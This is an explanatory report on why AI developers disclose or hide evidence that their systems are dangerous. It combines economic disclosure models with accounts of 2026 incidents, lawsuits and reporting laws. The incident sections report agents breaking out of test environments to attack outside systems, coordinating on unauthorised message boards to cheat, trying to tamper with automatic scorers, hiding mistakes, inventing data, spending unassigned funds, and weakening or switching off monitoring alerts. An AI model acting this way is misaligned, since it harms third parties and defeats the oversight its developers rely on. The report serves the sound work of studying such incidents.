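# Incentives that push AI developers to disclose evidence of danger

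## When a company gains by revealing bad news about its own product

Several incentives can lead an AI developer to tell outsiders that its own systems could cause serious harm. They matter most for frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies run most of the tests on their models and keep the records of how they behave, so they usually learn of a danger before any regulator, customer or victim does. The law requires them to report some of what they find, but they can choose whether to publish much of the rest. A company whose sales depend on trust has clear reasons to keep bad findings private, yet some companies publish them anyway. Since about 1980, economists have studied when a seller gains by revealing bad news about its own product. Their answers apply fairly well to AI, though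 better to mildly bad findings than to the worst ones.

Evidence of danger means a test result, incident or internal finding suggesting that an AI system can cause serious harm. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report: safety test results, including those from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave); incidents in which a system caused death, serious injury, damage to infrastructure or a security breach; near misses; and signs that a model can deceive people, help build weapons or seek power. Public records cover only part of this. Kolt and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports, all about tangible harms from systems already in use. Near misses and test results stay with the developer until it or one of its employees discloses them.

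A developer that finds or suspects a danger can disclose the evidence, stay silent, dispute the evidence, or avoid testing so that there is nothing to disclose. It can disclose to everyone (public disclosure) or only to a regulator, insurer or customer (private disclosure). It can dispute the evidence by denying it outright or by denying its cause or importance. In practice, companies combine these choices. A company may report an incident but contest its cause, or publish a test report with the worst result toned down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders who work from public information rarely have enough detail to know whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. A developer can also dispute evidence by putting pressure on whoever found the problem. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), developers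 have targeted AI researchers over their research, and some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings.

A company that finds evidence of danger in its own model has several reasons to stay silent or dispute it. Customers who read that the model is dangerous may wait or buy from a rival, and investors may mark down a company whose best model looks unsafe to release. Regulators may also step in. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, expect scrutiny to follow if a developer admits that its models work with little human oversight. Plaintiffs can use a company's own test report to prove that it knew of a danger. Politicians can attack the company as reckless, or as an alarmist that wants rules to hold back its competitors. Charnock and colleagues add two less selfish reasons. Details of how a company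 uses its models can give away trade secrets, and details of its safeguards can help an attacker, or a misaligned model (one whose behaviour departs from what its developer or user intended), get around them. Unlike silence, dispute is still possible after the evidence is out.

### A rule for when disclosure pays

A simple rule with four terms illustrates how these pressures combine with the opposing ones. Every dollar figure in it is invented.

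| Term | Meaning | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| D | Cost of the bad news itself | Lawsuits built on the disclosure |
| B | Benefit of being the one to tell it | A reputation for candour; customers who reward it |
| q | Chance that the news comes out anyway | Victims, staff and rivals who can speak |
| S | Extra penalty for having hidden it | Liability for concealment |

A company that discloses bears D and collects B, for a net cost of D − B. A company that stays silent pays nothing if the secret holds. If the secret fails, which happens with probability q, the company bears D and S together. So disclosure pays when

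D − B < q × (D + S).

If D = $200 million, S = $300 million and B = 0, disclosure costs $200 million for certain, and silence has an expected cost of $500 million times q. The company should therefore disclose only if it puts the chance of exposure, q, above 40%. If candour also earns it $100 million in goodwill and customers, the net cost of disclosure falls to $100 million and the threshold falls to 20%.

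If B and S are both zero, the rule reduces to D < q × D, which can never hold. A company that gets no credit for telling and no extra punishment for hiding should therefore always stay quiet, even at q = 95%. The victims of the 2026 agent break-ins could speak for themselves, which raised q, but a high q gives a company reason to disclose only if it would also be punished for hiding or rewarded for telling.

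It is also harder to get a company to disclose a big danger than a small one. If S stays at $300 million and B at zero, raising D to $1 billion raises the threshold from 40% to 77%. A fixed penalty for concealment that works for a modest flaw does little for a grave one, so S has to grow with D if companies are to disclose their worst findings. Lawsuits can strengthen or weaken the incentive to disclose, and the suits against OpenAI involve both effects. A claim that punishes concealment raises S, while a claim that uses the company's own disclosures against it raises D.

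Denial also changes the calculation. If a company expects that disputing the evidence will halve its losses if exposed, silence costs $250 million times q in the first example, and the threshold doubles to 80%. Halving is a crude assumption, but it shows why contested evidence gives a company less reason to disclose. A successful denial reduces both the harm from the news and the penalty for hiding it, because people who doubt the danger also doubt that there was anything to hide.

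A developer can also influence q. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* describes how the terms of service of prominent AI tools commonly forbid or discourage the work needed to find and report vulnerabilities. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers let outside assessors see non-public information, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Timing matters even when exposure is nearly certain, because a developer with a product launch or funding round next month needs to keep its secret only until then.

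D depends on the kind of evidence the company holds. A finding that a model can break into well-defended software is alarming, but it is also a sign that the model is very capable, and capability is what the company sells. Charnock and colleagues observe that Anthropic announced a large jump in the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model before releasing it. Evidence of weak safeguards or poor internal controls has no such upside, and Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to share it.

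### Unraveling: why silence can look like an admission

The rule assumes that nobody thinks worse of a company that publishes nothing. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that this is wrong under some conditions. He imagined a salesman who knows several facts about his product and may report or conceal any of them. The salesman cannot lie, because the buyer can check his claims in a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. His commission grows with the amount he sells. The buyer knows all this, and so assumes that any fact the salesman conceals is very unfavourable. Milgrom called this attitude "extreme skepticism" and proved that the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that bears on the purchase. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, which Grossman published in final form the same year.

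Economists call the result unraveling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, by Kevin Smith of Stanford, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 tell employers their grades. Employers then assume that a silent student has the average of everyone else, which is 2.9. This underestimates a student with a 3.5, so she discloses her grades, as does everyone else above 2.9. The silent group now averages 2.45, which gives students between 2.45 and 2.9 a reason to disclose, and so on down. Eventually only the student at the very bottom has nothing to gain by disclosing, and employers can infer that a silent student has the lowest grades.

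The lesson from the students is encouraging when applied to developers. If everyone knew that each developer had run a certain test, and anyone could check the reported result, then every company except the one with the worst score would publish its result, even if the score was bad and no law required it. Something close to this may already happen with routine tests. Charnock and colleagues say that developers releasing a frontier model report scores on a couple of well-known benchmarks of software and research ability as standard practice. The scores usually appear in the system card, a report on the model's tests, limits and risks. Readers would question a system card that left them out.

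### Where the unraveling stops

Most evidence of danger is less likely to be disclosed than a benchmark score, partly because disclosure can itself be costly. Verrecchia's 1983 model, as Smith sets it out, adds a fixed cost, c, to any disclosure, whether the news is good or bad. If developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a company discloses only when its score exceeds what outsiders assume about silent companies by more than c, which puts the cut-off at 2c. With c = 0.1, every company scoring below 0.2 stays silent. With c = 0.25, the lower-scoring half stays silent, and from c = 0.5 upward no company discloses.

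AI developers sometimes have real commercial reasons to withhold details. When Anthropic prepared a 2025 report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work, it removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains models and how its models differ between generations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for catastrophic risks, compared the full and redacted versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts that publishing these details would plausibly help competitors, and confirms that Anthropic marked each cut in the text. Without an outside reviewer who can read the full version, the public cannot tell whether a company is protecting trade secrets or using them as an excuse.

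Verification is a second obstacle. Milgrom conceded that his proof rests on an extreme assumption, that the buyer can check both the product facts and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, later wrote in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) that his own results depend on managers being able to make announcements that others can verify. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but they can't rerun an internal incident or confirm that a list of incidents is complete.

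Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of many facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Frontier developers run many tests, and few outsiders have time to read what they publish. One outsider who does, the blogger thezvi (2026), worked through 186 pages of Anthropic's August 2026 disclosures for *Anthropic Risk Report*. He praised the company for revealing alarming information that it had no duty to reveal, but thought somewhat better of it only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

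Even a complete and honest report may not settle how dangerous a system is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk or on best practice. Unlike students' grades, two developers' claims of "low risk" are not on one agreed scale, so a company can dispute bad results and outsiders can discount good ones.

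Independent reviewers can narrow this gap. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents (systems that take actions with software tools over many steps) working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This was bad news about all four companies, and METR reached it using access they had given. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also stated that the companies had made no redactions that mattered to its conclusions, apart from those it explicitly noted. This is about as close as anyone has come to verifying a company's claim to have reported everything, though it covers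 only one study of one month.

The third obstacle is doubt about whether the company has any evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move their share price even when publishing it would not hurt the business. According to Smith, Dye's answer is that some managers have no news and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among them. Jung and Kwon's follow-up, *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), starts from the same uncertainty and reaches the same result, that companies disclose some of their news and withhold the rest.

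The size of the hiding place is easy to work out. Let safety again run evenly from 0 to 1, and let p be the chance that a developer holds test results. (Smith's notes use p for the opposite chance, that the manager knows nothing.) Developers with results below some cut-off T stay silent. The silent group then has two parts: developers without results, who make up a share 1 − p of all developers and average 0.5, and developers hiding results, who make up a share p × T and average T/2. Outsiders value every silent company at the average of the whole group:

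[(1 − p)/2 + pT²/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pT].

A developer at the cut-off does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so T must equal this average. Rearranging gives pT² + 2(1 − p)T − (1 − p) = 0, and the solution is T = s/(1 + s), where s = √(1 − p).

| Chance that a developer holds results (p) | Results it withholds | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Worst 49% | 5% |
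| 0.5 | Worst 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | Worst 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | Worst 9% | 90% |

Even when outsiders are 90% sure that a developer has results, the developer can withhold roughly the worst quarter of them. The cut-off is always below the average score, so the developer does disclose some below-average results, but for AI safety the withheld results are the ones outsiders most need to see. Smith also proves that if the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of disclosure depends only on p, not on the average or spread of the scores. In this model, then, higher stakes do not by themselves bring out more evidence, because outsiders have to know that the evidence exists.

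Outsiders often assume that a company has evidence about the safety of a released model, since customers and regulators expect a system card. They may think it very unlikely that the company has had an internal near miss or a worrying result from an unannounced experiment.

These models leave out some reasons to disclose bad news. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that managers publish bad forecasts more often than such models can explain. He suggests that the error is the assumption that managers care only about today's share price. Real managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, fear lawsuits over late disclosure, or expect the news to affect sales. In the rule above, Smith's first reason belongs to B, the second belongs to S, and the third can raise either B or D.

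### The incentive not to test

Dye's model on its own gives every developer a reason to test, because a developer that tests in secret can publish a good score and withhold a bad one. At p = 0.5, it can expect an average valuation of about 0.59, against 0.41 for a developer with no results to show.

The penalty for concealment changes this, because it falls only on a company that had something to conceal. In the first example, D is $200 million, S is $300 million and B is zero. With q at 40%, a developer that tests and finds the danger loses $200 million if it discloses, and the same on average if it hides the result. If a developer never ran the test, someone else may still reveal the danger. If the chance of that is also 40%, the developer's expected loss is 40% of D alone, or $80 million, so not testing saves it $120 million. The true saving may be larger, because the danger is less likely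 to come out when employees have no test result to leak.

A tougher penalty for concealment can make the problem worse. If S were only $100 million, the developer would hide the bad result at an expected cost of $120 million, and not having the evidence would save it just $40 million. Raising S to $300 million brings a company that already has evidence to the point of disclosing it, but also triples the savings from having none. Uncertainty about p protects these savings, because outsiders who cannot tell an untested model from one that tested badly give both the same middling valuation. They would give the lowest valuation to a company they knew was withholding results.

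Developers also have reasons to test. Testing lets a developer fix a fault before it hurts anyone, and courts can hold a maker liable for dangers it should have known about as well as those it knew about. A clean result also has value. If the developer sees a 25% chance that a test will find the danger, the test is profitable if a clean result is worth more than $40 million. If the chance is 75%, a clean result has to be worth more than $360 million. A company that decides by profit will therefore run the tests it expects to pass and put off the ones it expects to fail.

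Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, warn that pressure to publish facts about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, in case they find something they would have to disclose. Their concern is internal deployment, the use of models inside a developer for sensitive work such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's own systems. Outsiders see less of this use than of any released product. Charnock and colleagues do not claim that any particular company has avoided examining itself for this reason. Direct proof would be hard to get, because there is no record of a test that nobody ran.

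Their main remedy is for developers to publish high-level summaries and give sensitive details privately to regulators or trusted reviewers, who can agree to keep their findings confidential. This lowers D for the company, and Charnock and colleagues expect it to make developers less averse to scrutiny. They accept that a regulator may still dislike what it reads. They also argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to publish a framework for managing risk that anyone can later hold against them. This argument is stronger against false statements than against ignorance, because a developer that never looked for a problem can still describe its framework truthfully.

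Two other parts of their proposal do more to address ignorance. First, developers would report at least every 90 days, and sooner after any significant change. SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries to the state on catastrophic risk from internal use. When everyone knows a report is due, p rises towards 1 for whatever the report must contain, and silence starts to look like an admission again. Second, Charnock and colleagues would ask developers how they have stress-tested their safeguards, and whether they have checked if a model can be made to fool the systems that monitor it. A company that has not tested must say so or lie. This works only for dangers that someone thought to ask about.

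Outside testers can find problems that a developer did not look for. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. SB 53 does not require third-party evaluation, so for now a developer that would rather not know about such problems can decline to invite outside testers.

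## The 2026 agent break-ins: which companies disclosed, and when

When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim has its own records of the attack and can publish them before the developer does. Several developers faced this situation within a few months in 2026. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times article, reports that AI systems from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. A fifth developer, Moonshot AI of China, also reported a misalignment incident months after it happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

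| Developer and outside system | Event | When the company knew | Disclosure | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Told the victim on July 20 and the public on July 21 | The victim's public notice of July 16 |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | August | Told the Australian government on September 10 | Apparently OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack |
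| OpenAI: dormant German wiki | Spring | Weeks before September 4 | Public confirmation on September 5 | Outside researchers' report of September 4 |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | After the event | Public announcement on July 30 | OpenAI's announcement, nine days earlier |
| Meta: outside systems | Months earlier | After the event | Disclosure on August 5 | Anthropic's announcement, six days earlier |
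| Google: outside systems | Before September | After the event | Confirmation in September | A press report |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and the agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped them and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI says in its technical report that it noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. It says it told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21.

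Announcing an incident one day after finding it is very quick. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first such action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* OpenAI took 13 days from July 8, when the agents first got out of their test environment.

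The disclosure record looks worse when measured from the first warning. OpenAI's report says that around May 26 one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI reported the flaw in the server's software to its maker on July 6 and resumed cyber testing on July 7. According to the report, the leaders in charge of incident response had not yet understood what the agents' messages meant, and some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In reporting the flaw, OpenAI followed a long-standing custom in computer security, but it had no similar custom for evidence about the agents themselves.

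By July 20, OpenAI could hardly have kept its link to the attack secret. Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack, and OpenAI needed its help to replace exposed credentials. The chance of exposure, q, was therefore close to 1, and concealing the link from a victim that was already investigating would have carried a large extra penalty, S. Announcing it quickly was good conduct, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves when it has a real choice.

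The news also had an upside for the company. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", treated it as evidence of what advanced models can do, and encouraged defenders to apply for access to its own models. Later, on July 28, it added the less flattering details that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other tests.

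### What METR and Redwood added

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary with the same title that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' recorded reasoning, and that they took no payment.

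Before the reviewers' report, people had thought that one or two agents were responsible for the attack, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that OpenAI had named in July, accounted for roughly 5%.

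They also corrected the account of the agents' motive. OpenAI's July announcement said that the agents were after the test's solutions. Greenblatt reports that their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. This is arguably more worrying than stealing answers, which spoils only one test, because an agent that can manipulate scoring could spoil the evidence a developer relies on to judge whether a model is safe. A more reassuring finding was that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

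METR states that OpenAI made no redactions important to METR's conclusions, apart from those noted in the report. The scope, which the reviewers had agreed with OpenAI, was a bigger limit. The review covered almost nothing outside July 7–13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the adequacy of the company's investigation. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Outsiders still depend on OpenAI's own account to judge whether it should have acted sooner.

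In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Apollo will check whether existing safeguards would catch a model working covertly against its developer. The August review covered neither subject. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact in which it had promised independent assessments.

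### The cases that came out late

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it to leave messages. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers published their findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

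OpenAI said in its defence that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Its statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, cited three earlier publications about agents using the internet in unintended ways. The defence has some merit, since the general problem was public. But a company that accepts this reasoning can withhold every later case of a known problem, including cases that would show the problem growing.

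The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agents entered the Australian portal in June, and the company told the government on September 10, at least 72 days later. OpenAI had known since August, so it had the evidence for 10 to 40 days before telling the government. It did so five days after admitting its silence about the wiki.

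On July 30, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty evaluations that went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic, which has a reputation for publishing its own test failures, had therefore also missed real intrusions for months. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Meta's disclosure on August 5 also came months after the event. Google was the last of the four American companies to speak, confirming what the press had already reported.

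### OpenAI's disclosure framework

When OpenAI admitted the wiki episode, it promised criteria for reporting misalignment. It published them on September 16 in a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

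OpenAI defines misalignment as any behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It does not promise to publish every case. Any employee may flag a case and ask for it to be published. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened and decide whether to publish it, which facts to share and whether an affected outsider needs private notice first.

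*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks for disclosure. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving third parties, go to a larger investigation with no fixed deadline. OpenAI may issue an early notice in these cases, but Outlook India's *You Are Freed* quotes the company as saying that its security and legal obligations take precedence over the framework when a third party is affected.

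OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on its framework's slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets firm deadlines for misbehaviour that stays inside the company but none for break-ins. Some delay is justified, because publishing too early can expose a victim whose systems are still vulnerable. But OpenAI could have set a long deadline, or a deadline for telling the victim privately. The Medicare disclosure, which came weeks after OpenAI knew about the incident, might have met the new rules.

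OpenAI's own staff also make every decision. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but according to Reuters those leaders had kept the wiki episode quiet. The framework makes cases harder to forget and leaves more employees aware of what the company has decided to withhold, which raises q, but it adds no penalty for withholding.

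### The later batches and the count

The first six reports show how slow the old practice was. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered several of the cases on May 25 (114 days before publication), another on July 9 (69 days before) and another on August 9 (38 days before). In some cases, models hid mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the public internet without permission. None seemed as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

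In mid-October OpenAI disclosed four more cases, all from June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company learned of three of them only in August or September. OpenAI rated two of the four as critical. In one of those two, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another of the four, on June 26, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

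Disclosure deadlines cannot shorten this kind of delay, because they have no effect until someone notices the event. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement-learning and evaluation traffic, which should help more. On October 6, one of its automated graders tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation. OpenAI had published the case by October 16, which suggests that the company can disclose an event soon after it happens if it notices quickly.

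Forlini counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's page as of that date. She put the earliest in January, but her September article and Fried and Sabin both date one of the first six cases to October 2025. On October 20 OpenAI reported that agents had weakened and switched off alerts in a system that monitors its models, bringing the number of published incidents to at least 20. OpenAI listed no affected outsiders and said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

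Other counts are higher because they cover different things. Manifold's 59 cases span several companies and run from July 2025 to September 2026. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, counts 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control. These figures don't measure how often agents misbehave, and OpenAI warns against reading its reports that way. A company's total depends partly on how hard it looks for incidents and how much it publishes, so a developer that reports more can look more dangerous.

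Manifold found that the root cause was fully disclosed for only 24% of the incidents in its ledger, and the exact model and version for only 12%. A company can therefore disclose an incident but withhold the details other developers need to check for the same fault.

### What the law requires

Most of the disclosures above were voluntary, in that the two main laws on AI incidents require developers to report privately to a government body but not to tell the public.

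California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

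The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law treats a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

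Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the 2026 break-ins, so only the deception category seems likely to apply. The Hugging Face attack could fit, since ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, and some agents tried to tamper with logs. A company could respond that the agents seldom tried to deceive people, as METR and Redwood found. The public may never learn which view a developer took, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

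The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice sets deadlines, counted from when the provider learns of the incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. OpenAI signed in full, and The Next Web notes that this weakens its claim that there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

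The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power only on August 2, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and before the wiki report. The Act also may not cover the research model that carried out most of the attack, because its duties apply to models on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release that model.

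| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who is told | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to publish | 6 or 12 business days; none for complex cases | The public | None |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | State of California | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

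The penalties differ enough to change a company's decision. Suppose that disclosure would cost a developer $200 million and earn it no credit. If the only extra penalty for concealment is $1 million, disclosing saves money only if the developer thinks the chance of exposure is above 99.5%. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, which lowers the threshold to 25%. These figures assume that exposure always brings the maximum fine, which overstates the deterrent. They also assume that a confidential report costs as much as a public one, which overstates the cost of reporting confidentially.

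### Did candour spread, or did exposure force each company to speak?

The timing of the announcements somewhat supports the idea that candour spread from one company to the next. Anthropic made its announcement nine days after OpenAI, and Meta followed six days later. The Hugging Face attack gave every developer a reason to search its own records. A company that found a break-in could now present it as one case of an industry-wide problem, which made disclosure less damaging than it would have been for the first company to come forward.

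Earlier disclosures are evidence against this reading. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic was therefore publishing incidents before any other company could have set it an example. Google disclosed only after a press report, even though other companies had been disclosing incidents all summer.

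The rival explanation, that companies disclosed the break-ins once exposure was likely, fits the timing better. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack while the victim was investigating it. It knew about the wiki but said nothing until outsiders published, and it acknowledged the RubyGems intrusion only after others had reported it. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures are harder to classify. Both companies faced a real risk of exposure because their victims could have spoken at any time, but the dates alone don't show whether that risk led them to disclose.

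A third explanation is that one company's disclosure can lead others to disclose, even without new candour or a specific threat. In Dye's model, a company can hide less as outsiders become more confident that it has evidence. After July 21, outsiders had good reason to suspect that any developer running similar tests had recorded similar incidents. In this model, though, the worst findings are still the last to be disclosed.

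The exposure reading fits OpenAI's reports of purely internal misbehaviour least well. Outsiders would have struggled to discover that agents had switched off monitoring alerts inside the company, and the news did not advertise the product. OpenAI published it anyway, five weeks after adopting a framework that it had promised only because outsiders had exposed the wiki episode, so the exposure of one incident led to the voluntary disclosure of others. The number of incidents that remain hidden is unknown, because these counts would omit any break-in that the developer kept quiet and that neither the victim nor the press noticed.

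## The lawsuits against OpenAI: liability for silence and for disclosure

A company that hides a danger may later have to pay the people it failed to warn, but if it publishes evidence of the danger, plaintiffs may quote that evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI faces both problems in cases brought by bereaved families, injured users, nonprofit groups and about ten US states. Claims that OpenAI failed to disclose dangers add to S (the penalty for hiding), and claims that rely on what it published add to D (the cost of the bad news). As of mid-November 2026, no court is known to have found OpenAI liable in any of these cases, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what it knew and did are still allegations.

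### Suits over silence

The duty to warn is a maker's legal duty to tell users of dangers it knows or should know about. In California, even a careful maker can be liable for failing to warn of a risk that the best scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed. The duty can also continue after the sale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of the law that courts often consult, makes this depend on whether the maker should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify users and reach them with a warning they can act on, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. OpenAI can put a message in front of every ChatGPT user within hours, whereas a firm that sold lathes decades ago can plead that it doesn't know who owns them now.

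Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their claims included failure to warn. Their son Adam, who was 16, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's automated moderation flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody ended the conversations or alerted the family. In an amended complaint that October, they also alleged that OpenAI had twice relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide in the year before his death, and changed their accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

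That change matters because of punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, one of its officers, directors or managing agents must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. An internal warning that reached senior managers and went no further is therefore among the most damaging evidence a plaintiff can find against a company.

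Punitive damages also grow with the harm, unlike the fixed penalties in SB 53. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, which leaves room for large multiples. If a company caught concealing a danger always loses four times D on top of D itself, and candour earns it no credit, disclosing costs less on average once the chance of exposure passes 20%. That threshold is the same for a $200 million danger and a $1 billion one, whereas with S fixed at $300 million, the larger danger had a threshold of 77%. The real deterrent is weaker, because courts do not multiply a company's lost sales, and a near miss that injures nobody leaves no compensation to multiply.

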